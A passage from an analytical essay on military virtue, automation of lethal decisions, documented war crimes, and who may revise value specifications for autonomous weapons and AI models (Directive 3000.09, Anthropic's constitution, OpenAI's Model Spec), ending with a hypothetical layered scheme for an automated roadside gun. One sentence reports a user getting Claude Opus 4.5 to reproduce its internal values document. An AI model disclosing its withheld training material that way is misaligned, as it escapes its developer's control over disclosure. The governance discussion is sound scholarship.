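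Wertheimer, in *The Moral Singularity of Military Professionalism*, sees a deeper difficulty in the warrior's aim. Medicine aims at health, and its tools and skills exist to produce it. The warrior aims at victory in violence. People don't design grenades to save lives or judge them by how many they save. The warrior's skill works equally well for a just cause or an unjust one. Armies can protect people, but Wertheimer counts that as just one way of using the skill.

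Wertheimer's description fits grenades better than it fits a profession that examines its members on the law of war. But showing that soldiering is a practice in MacIntyre's sense would not achieve much. He allows that some practices may be evil, so soldiering could meet every part of his definition while soldiers got better at the wrong thing. The farmer's safety depends on whether soldiers regard sparing him as part of doing their job well.

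### Losing a skill by not using it

Aristotle thought people become just by doing just acts, and *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) applies this idea to automation. A person learns honesty by telling the truth, at first with guidance from someone honest, and eventually sees whom to tell, when and how much. Soldiers learn to use force well in a similar way. If machines take over decisions about force, soldiers lose the practice that builds the skill, and Vallor calls this moral deskilling. It would happen even if the machines decided better than people, according to Vallor, who grants Arkin's most optimistic predictions for the sake of argument.

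Adding a human supervisor does not solve the problem. Some systems give the supervisor only a fraction of a second to veto a shot, and one supervisor may have to watch dozens or hundreds of robots. Vallor also argues that people are qualified to overrule a decision only if they have made many decisions of the same kind, learned from the results and been corrected by an expert. After a generation of automation, no one would have that experience. Reading about the laws of war cannot replace it, and she doubts that simulators have enough of war's detail and moral gravity.

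Vallor reports no measurements and acknowledges that whether a given technology deskills people is an empirical question. Her own account of expertise also creates a difficulty, because it requires feedback that staged scenarios can provide but combat often does not.

Vallor also thinks military virtue ties soldiers to the society they fight for and lets them return to it as something other than hired killers. That is a reason to want skilled soldiers even if machines spare just as many civilians, but it isn't evidence that a specification has failed to capture good judgment. She would prefer that armies automate only where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate, and elsewhere use AI to point out morally relevant facts or give soldiers feedback on their decisions.

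### Virtue that depends on the institution

In a 2015 version of the argument, Vallor wrote that soldiers can acquire military virtue only in war. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, replies that most soldiers see too little combat to form habits from it, and that if military virtue could be learned only in combat, Congress would also be unfit to oversee the armed forces.

Hovd discusses Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between US troops and fleeing villagers at My Lai, Vietnam, on March 16, 1968, while soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people. Hovd traces Thompson's intervention partly to his upbringing in a family that valued integrity and denounced the racism around it. Redgwell quotes the physician Lord Moran's similar view that "a man of character in peace becomes a man of courage in war." But some of the killers presumably came from decent families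 too, so upbringing cannot be the whole explanation.

Another of Hovd's examples comes from Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger. In Afghanistan in 2004, a girl of five or six walked past Scharre's sniper team with some goats, acting as a spotter for the Taliban. Scharre believed she was a lawful target. Nobody on the team suggested shooting her, then or when they discussed the failed mission afterwards. They hardly needed experience of war to know it would be wrong, which supports Hovd. Their restraint could also easily have gone unrecorded, since nobody had to mention it.

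Hovd places part of military virtue in the institution, meaning its roles, rules, customs and equipment. He compares it to basketball. When the professional league widened the lane in front of the basket in 1951 and again in 1964, the tallest stars lost some of their advantage, though their abilities had not changed. Likewise, an officer whose character stays the same can become worse at acting well because the institution has changed.

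Hovd's main case is drones, which made air strikes cheaper, so governments could carry out more of them. The Obama administration's lawyers argued that using aircraft to kill enemy leaders was legally nothing new. Hovd objects that this argument leaves out scale, and therefore the effect on civilians of living under armed aircraft. Operators might judge each strike well while nobody judged the campaign as a whole. He therefore thinks deskilling is more likely among leaders than among operators.

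Although Hovd is a virtue ethicist, he sees little ethical problem with moving knowledge from professionals' intuitions into technology and institutional structures, provided the institution as a whole doesn't lose it. This somewhat supports the case for storing judgment. But his drone example shows that new equipment can change how following a rule affects people even when the rule stays the same, and somebody has to notice that change.

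### Pilots at a distance and commanders who defer

Some philosophers think that soldiers who kill from a safe distance have so little use for courage or mercy that they should rely mainly on rules. Rebera and Wood (2025) reply in *Virtues and Rules in War* that hard cases require careful deliberation whether a soldier starts from rules or from virtues. A pilot who is safe and rested can deliberate better than an infantryman under fire, so we should expect more of the pilot.

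Their evidence from Ukraine is a single surrender, which the Wall Street Journal reported in 2023. Ukrainian drones had chased a Russian draftee, Ruslan Anitin, along his trench. He came out, raised his hands and pleaded for his life. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated. After officers of their brigade briefly conferred, the Ukrainians guided him to their lines and took him prisoner. The pilot who first made contact said he felt sorry for Anitin, "even though he has killed our boys." One case can show that a pilot can feel compassion for someone seen over a video link, but not how often pilots do. The law also protects soldiers who surrender, so an obedient pilot who felt nothing might have spared him too. And because people still made the decision, the case doesn't address Vallor's worry about automation.

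Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, focus on commanders who keep formal authority over decisions but grow used to accepting the machine's answer. Both teach at the US Army Command and General Staff School. They argue that repeated deference shapes character just as repeated judgment does, so a commander's decisions could improve while the commander's own judgment declines.

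By late 2023, Israeli officers selecting targets in Gaza were reportedly treating the output of AI systems as recommendations for lethal action and deciding on each in twenty seconds or less. The process reportedly had a 10 percent error rate. At twenty seconds each, an officer could approve 180 targets an hour. If the officer caught none of the errors, about 18 would be wrong, and nothing in that hour would teach the officer which ones.

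Ringquist and Thompson don't oppose the software, but they want staffs to train both with and without it. They do not measure anyone's judgment, but an army that trained both ways could test their claim by comparing officers' unaided decisions before and after a year of using AI.

### Evidence that training restrains soldiers

The best-known study of ethics training in combat is by the Army psychiatrist Christopher Warner and colleagues (2011), who published *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* in The Lancet. They studied an American infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq. Seven to eight months into a fifteen-month tour, the soldiers' own leaders showed them film clips and led discussions about them. The researchers compared anonymous surveys of 397 randomly selected soldiers before the training and 421 three months after it:

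| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a noncombatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |

These are large changes for a short program. But the study had no untrained comparison group, so a change in the fighting could explain part of the improvement, especially since combat intensity was the strongest predictor of misconduct. Soldiers who had just learned the approved answers may also have been more likely to give them. Even after training, about two in five did not say they would report a comrade.

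*The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), a study by the ICRC, covered the Australian and Philippine armies as well as armed groups in Mali, South Sudan and Colombia. It concluded that teaching the law together with the values behind it influences fighters more than teaching the law alone. This revised the ICRC's 2004 study, which had put legal norms ahead of values. The 2018 study also found that informal socialization among peers can reinforce or undermine official training.

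Andrew Bell, a political scientist who worked on the ICRC study, surveyed cadets at West Point and in university officer-training programs, along with serving soldiers. In *Combatant Socialization and Norms of Restraint* (2022), he describes a conflict between protecting civilians, protecting one's own troops and gaining a military advantage. Training could change which of these aims people preferred, but apparently only intensive training moved them from protecting troops toward protecting civilians. Most cadets have never fought, so some of this judgment can form before they make any lethal decisions. A survey of cadets can't establish whether it survives sustained combat.

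### Units that passed on the wrong standard

While the ICRC was studying the Australian Army, the judge Paul Brereton was already investigating Australia's special forces for the country's military inspector-general. His report, published in November 2020, found credible information that they had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents in Afghanistan. It implicated 25 current or former members of the forces, some as accessories. None of the killings happened in the heat of battle. Some patrol commanders had told junior soldiers to shoot a prisoner as their first kill, a custom known as "blooding." Soldiers also carried "throwdowns," such as weapons or radios, to place beside the dead before photographing them.

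These men were among the most experienced and highly trained soldiers Australia had. Newcomers learned by doing, alongside veterans they admired. Aristotle and Vallor say people acquire virtue this way, but here the newcomers learned to murder. A patrol commander could advance or ruin a junior soldier's career, so junior soldiers who wanted any of what MacIntyre calls external goods had reason to stay silent.

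Brereton found that soldiers routinely embellished operational reports and sometimes fabricated them, so a model trained on those reports would have falsely learned that the victims were armed.

In Britain, a public inquiry led by the judge Charles Haddon-Cave has been examining whether special forces killed detainees and other unarmed people during raids in Afghanistan between 2010 and 2013, and whether anyone covered it up. In testimony released in December 2025, a former senior officer at special forces headquarters, known as N1466, said he had become convinced in 2011 that unlawful killings were happening. In some raids, the dead outnumbered the weapons recovered. Reports also kept describing detainees who went back into a building to help with a search and then reached for a weapon. N1466 said he took this to the director of special forces, who ordered only a review of tactics. This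 is one officer's testimony, not a finding of the inquiry. If it is accurate, an experienced officer recognized from the paperwork that there were unlawful killings, which the men on the raids were not reporting.

### How quickly leaders can change a practice

Leaders can also change a military profession much faster than they can change a treaty. In February 2025, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to replace the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and said he did not want lawyers acting as "roadblocks." CBS News reported the same month that he had loosened limits on air strikes and special operations raids outside conventional battlefields. In September he told generals and admirals that American forces would not fight with "stupid rules of engagement," and he repeated the phrase in March 2026, in the first days of the war against Iran.

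The standing rules of engagement stayed the same, but an officer would have good reason to think that superiors now wanted a broader reading of their definition of hostile intent. Leaders control promotions and appointments, so they can change how people apply a rule without rewriting it.

Some of the old practice survived. NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior military lawyer at US Southern Command had disputed the legality of strikes on suspected drug boats before they began, and that higher officials had overruled him.

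A specification might resist this kind of pressure better than people do. In Arkin's governor, changing the constraints that came from the laws of war required two keys, and a speech would not have altered them. But a determined leadership could order both keyholders to use their keys, or replace the keyholders.

### What helped forces correct themselves

International forces in Afghanistan partly corrected themselves. Their headquarters set up a unit to track civilian casualties in 2008, and the next year General Stanley McChrystal restricted air strikes on houses. The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 596 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces in 2009 and 440 in 2010, a 26 percent fall in a year when the number of foreign troops rose. The command knew that the UN and the Afghan government were also counting its mistakes. But Gaston's investigator still considered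 the broad use of "hostile intent" a main cause of casualties in 2011 and 2012.

The other cases went uncorrected for longer:

| Case | Early warning | What brought about a wider inquiry | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Lai, 1968 | Thompson reported the killings that day | A former soldier's letter to officials and members of Congress | 1 year |
| Australian special forces, 2009–2013 | Complaints from Afghans and rumors among soldiers | A sociologist's research for the military | 3 years or more after the last killings |
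| British special forces, 2010–2013 (alleged) | Officers' concerns in 2011 | Court cases by Afghan families and reporting by the BBC | 11 years |

In each case someone knew or suspected early that something was badly wrong. Some people in the community still had good judgment, but they could not make the institution act. Outsiders, or insiders who went outside the chain of command, usually had to force it to act.

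Gray's *Military Virtue in Practice* describes a review of the Australian Army's profession, ordered in September 2024, which treats self-regulation as one of the profession's three pillars. Gray argues that example, repetition and mentorship, the remedy armies tend to prefer, will guard against moral drift. They can if the mentors are good, but in the units Brereton investigated, mentors were the source of the drift, and more mentoring would have made it worse.

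Dissent needs protection because soldiers depend on the people they would have to report. It also needs roles broad enough for people to see what they are part of. In *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, MacIntyre (1999) imagines J, whose society assigns every role its own responsibilities. J schedules trains and has been taught that their cargo is not his concern, even when they are carrying people to extermination camps. An analyst who checks only whether coordinates are in the right format is in a similar position, and could work on thousands of strikes without ever having grounds to object to one.

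### Whether someone still has to make the lethal decisions

Most of the people who exposed these failures were not making lethal decisions at the time. They included a sociologist, UN staff, journalists, and an officer reading reports at a headquarters. An army could keep people like them even after it had automated every shot. It would need to show them honest records. A drone's sensor log is harder to embellish than a patrol report, as long as the force keeps the log and lets outsiders see it.

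Thompson is harder to replace because he had no file to review and saw what was happening in time to save some of the villagers. When people do the killing, each of them is a possible witness and might refuse. A drone with no link to an operator has nobody in that position, and its software will hold fire only in situations that its makers' rules or training examples cover. Human presence does not guarantee that anyone will object, and many witnesses on the Australian patrols said nothing for years. But a force that removes its soldiers from the decision loses the chance that one of them will object before the shot, and a later inquiry cannot make up for that loss.

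A military profession can keep its ability to correct itself without having people make every lethal decision. It might be enough for some soldiers to keep making these decisions in the kinds of situations machines also handle, with someone inspecting the results, while others train on staged scenarios. Nobody has measured how many decisions a person must make to stay competent, or how soon the ability fades, so an army that automates most of its decisions is guessing at how much practice its soldiers need.

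## Deciding who may revise the specification, and how often

An inquiry into a wrongful killing does little to prevent another unless someone then changes the rules, the data or the weapon. An army can leave these changes to a few people who rarely make them, or it can revise its specification constantly.

### Freezing the text or changing it

A frozen specification is easier to test. If engineers spend six months testing a weapon's software and a programmer then changes it, the results apply to a version that nobody is using. Freezing also helps investigators, because they can compare what the weapon did with a single text, and no commander can tell them that a different rule applied that week.

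The best reason for freezing the specification is that people under pressure tend to loosen a standard a little at a time. Suppose a gun may fire only if there is at least a 95 percent chance that its target is laying a bomb. By the earlier calculation, that threshold implies that a wrongful killing is 19 times as bad as a missed bomber. After each bad month, the command lowers the threshold by two percentage points. Each cut looks minor, but after five the threshold is 85 percent and the ratio is below 6. Nobody proposed valuing a farmer's life less, but the command now gives it less than a third of its former weight.

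But freezing the specification also makes its mistakes permanent. The Union army's code of 1863 let a commander "in great straits" refuse to take prisoners, and if governments had frozen the law then, commanders could still do so today. The soldiers at the base would have to go on treating anyone digging at night as a bomb-layer, even after the farmers began digging at night to irrigate.

Even if no one may revise the specification, people can reinterpret its words, as armies have done with "hostile intent." An open revision is at least dated and signed, so critics can see what changed and who changed it.

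### How AI companies revise their value documents

AI developers face the same choice with the documents they use to shape their models' behavior. Anthropic published its current one in January 2026. It replaced a 2023 list of principles that drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to Fortune (2026). The new text contains a few hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. Shany observes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that, instead of clear-cut rules, many other parts offer broad principles, ranked priorities and examples to guide the model's choices.

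In *Claude's constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith credit many people inside and outside Anthropic, and several Claude models, with contributing to the text. But Anthropic decides what goes into it and calls it a living document, so the company could rewrite the hard constraints, which bind the model whatever its users ask. Shany notes that the document generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users and other operators, which gives outsiders a reason to care who revises it.

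The published versions don't show every change. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values in late 2025. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training, but the company did not publish the full constitution until January 2026. Until then, outsiders who wanted to hold Anthropic to its principles had only the 2023 list to go by.

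OpenAI revises its Model Spec in smaller steps. It published the first version in 2024 and describes the Spec as an evolving document that combines background values and explicit rules with a process for changing individual elements. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* explains the Spec's chain of command, in which platform-level rules outrank a developer's instructions, which outrank a user's. Developers and users can adjust much of what a model does, but only OpenAI can change the platform-level rules.

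OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an August 18, 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The update also removed guidance written for models that predate "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Changes in technology had made that guidance outdated, even if nobody's values had changed.

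Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026, but the draft has no revision history to compare with those of the other two.

An army that copied either company's approach would face a delay between revising the specification and changing how its weapons behave. In Anthropic's method, a model uses the constitution to criticize and revise its own answers during training, so a new text doesn't affect a model already trained on the old one. A drone in a warehouse would likewise keep applying the standard from its last training run. The army would need to know which version each weapon was trained on and be able to ground those trained on an old one.

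### What Directive 3000.09 requires when a weapon changes

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines autonomous weapons and contains the rules for modified weapons. The latest published version (2023) generally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts some defensive weapons that work under an operator's supervision, but only if they attack equipment, such as incoming missiles. An automated gun that picked out people beside a road would therefore need approval, unless an operator chose each target, which would make the gun semi-autonomous.

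A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version, in ways that fall outside the approval. Smaller changes require testing to make sure they haven't degraded critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more tests.

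The directive requires officials to verify, before a weapon is fielded, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior, so it doesn't favor freezing the specification. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

No clause in the directive deals specifically with a weapon that keeps learning after it is fielded. The requirement to test "any further changes to the system" presumably covers changes the weapon makes to itself. Officials have to compare the weapon with the version they approved, not the previous version, so many small updates could add up to a substantial difference. But the directive sets no numerical limit, so someone would have to keep measuring the difference and decide when it had become substantial.

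The directive handles norm shift worse than other kinds of change. The new electricity schedule at the roadside would count as a change in the gun's environment, and good monitoring would lead to new tests. A command's decision to accept less risk to farmers, however, would not trigger a new review. Officers would still have to follow their new rules of engagement when using the gun, but nothing in the directive would automatically send the gun's old threshold back to the officials who approved it.

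The Pentagon has rarely revised the directive itself. It issued the first version in November 2012 and the second in January 2023, and Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the second did not radically change the policy. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the 2023 version as the latest. On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell on September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

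Even a yearly review may be too slow. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated in six months (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worried more that the Pentagon would change its policy without thinking through the consequences.

### The argument over definitions

Whoever revises the directive also has to decide what it covers. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people conflate the terms and that the definitions need only an update.

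The confusion extends to the Pentagon, where an official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop." A year earlier, Horowitz (2025), who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, had pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz is right about the text, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment."

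*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research center CSIS, proposes a larger change. It argues that people still read the directive as applying only to drones and munitions, although the software that commands them increasingly decides what to strike. CSIS wants the definition to include any software agent that can select and engage targets without further intervention. But it also says the new definition would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader and could include software that only recommends targets to an officer. Under that reading, a substantial change to a system such as Maven might need senior approval, whereas the current directive exempts systems that leave the choice of target to an operator.

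Congress may take some of these decisions away from the Pentagon. The Senate's draft defense bill would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law, so the department could no longer drop them by itself. The draft would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment," but NOTUS notes that it doesn't explain what that judgment would look like. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the House version would require the Pentagon to update the directive but gives less detail about how. The Senate draft would also have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the "maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills." This assessment could provide some of the evidence missing from Vallor's argument about deskilling. Neither version was certain to become law.

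### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, but the two sides then failed to agree on who would set the limits on the military's use of Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that its models would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. Lawful purposes include autonomous weapons that have passed the directive's review, and the government can change what is lawful. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors in their Pentagon work.

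The government has a serious practical argument for controlling changes, since troops can't plan around a tool that its maker might switch off or alter during an operation. NSPM-11 tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The democratic argument is that voters can remove the politicians who set military policy but not a company's executives. CSIS also wants the government to own the software that directs drones, partly to protect it from "CEO-level decisions."

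There is also a case for giving the developer a say, since it may know better than its customer where its model fails. A limit in a contract can be changed only if both parties consent, much like the two keys in Arkin's governor, so a new defense secretary could not lift it alone. But Anthropic could agree to drop the limit if its views or finances changed.

Courts have ruled differently on two separate designations. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. *Anthropic Beat the Pentagon in Court* (Isenberg, 2026) reports that she called it "arbitrary and capricious" and retaliation that violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had enough grounds to conclude that keeping Claude in its systems posed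 a national security risk covered by law. Anthropic disagreed and was considering further review. The litigation concerns how the government may treat a supplier, so even a final ruling might not settle who should decide what an AI model may do in war.

### Why lethal force is a hard test

Killing is harder to govern with a value specification than most of what AI models do. Nobody can undo a shot, whereas a user can often have a chatbot's bad answer corrected in the next message. Enemies look for gaps in the specification and exploit them. Mistakes can be recorded as successes, and experts disagree about how much civilian harm is excessive, so the people revising the specification often can't tell whether they have improved it.

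In other ways a weapon is an unusually easy case. A gun has very few possible actions, and holding fire is often a safe default, whereas a chatbot gets questions on every subject and can harm the person who asked by refusing to answer. In war, treaties and a chain of command also determine who may change many of the rules, but no comparable authority exists on how an AI model should advise someone about a divorce. A specification that worked well at the roadside would therefore be weak evidence that the same approach could govern a general-purpose model. OpenAI's experience with frequent updates also doesn't show that an army could safely change a weapon's standards that often.

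### A layered scheme for the roadside gun

An army can revise some parts of the specification and leave others fixed, because the parts go out of date at different rates. In a hypothetical scheme for the automated gun at the base, no operator can change the prohibitions, a named authority sets the thresholds, and the base frequently updates the indicators, which are the signs that someone may be laying a bomb.

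| | Prohibitions | Thresholds | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Never fire at someone who is surrendering. Never fire while the base can keep traffic off the road | Fire only if the chance that the person is laying a bomb is at least 90 percent | Which hours, tools and movements suggest a bomb |
| Who may change it | Two keyholders outside the operational command | The regional commander, with written reasons | The base's intelligence officer |
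| What triggers a revision | A change in the law, or an inquiry finding that the prohibition was defective | New rules of engagement, a wrongful killing, fresh judges who reject the old verdicts, or six months without renewal | A new electricity schedule, planting season or enemy trick, or a flagged spot with no bomb |
| How it could fail | The drafters leave a gap, or leaders replace the keyholders | Small cuts add up, or nobody does the reviews | Nobody hears the news, or it never reaches the gun |

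The second prohibition rules out many shots. If no vehicle is due before morning, the base can keep the road closed until the disposal team has inspected the spot. Even with a convoy ten minutes away, someone can radio the driver to stop. Insurgents would eventually notice that the gun doesn't fire on a closed road and could bury bombs there every night. The disposal team would then face more danger, and soldiers would press to remove the prohibition. Requiring two keyholders from outside the command gives everyone time to consider that demand.

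If the commander doesn't renew the threshold after six months, the gun stops firing. This makes someone decide again whether 90 percent is still right, although a busy commander may just sign the renewal. Whoever has authority over the threshold also needs staff to review it. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee its responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. An office that short of staff could have authority over a threshold but nobody free to review it.

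The frequent updates could undermine the layers above them. Suppose the intelligence officer adds "adult man near the road after midnight" to the signs of a bomb-layer. The threshold would still be 90 percent, but the gun would reach it for many more people. The officer should therefore be able to make the gun more cautious immediately, but should need the commander's signature for any change that would let it fire at more people. But when insurgents adopt a new trick, the gun may miss it until the commander signs, and soldiers could die in the meantime. Each update would also need to be tested quickly on recorded scenes, including people surrendering, to check that the prohibitions still work.

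The scheme works well if someone at the base hears that the pumps have begun running at night. In the earlier example, a flag from the detector first meant a 92 percent chance of a bomb, which is above the threshold. Once the intelligence officer enters the new schedule and the share of diggers who are farmers, the chance falls to 32 percent at most. The gun does not fire that night, and the commander doesn't have to change anything.

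If nobody hears about the pumps, the gun still calculates 92 percent for a farmer, and even a carefully chosen threshold does not save him. Only the prohibition then protects him, and it works without anyone knowing who he is because it depends on whether the base can stop the traffic. But if jamming prevents the base from reaching an approaching convoy, the prohibition no longer applies and the gun fires.

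In the morning the disposal team finds a shovel and no bomb. The intelligence officer can correct the indicators within an hour, and the commander has to review the threshold. An inquiry would then have to consider whether the gun should also hold fire when the base can't reach a convoy. Holding fire would have saved the farmer, but on another night it could get the soldiers in the first truck killed.
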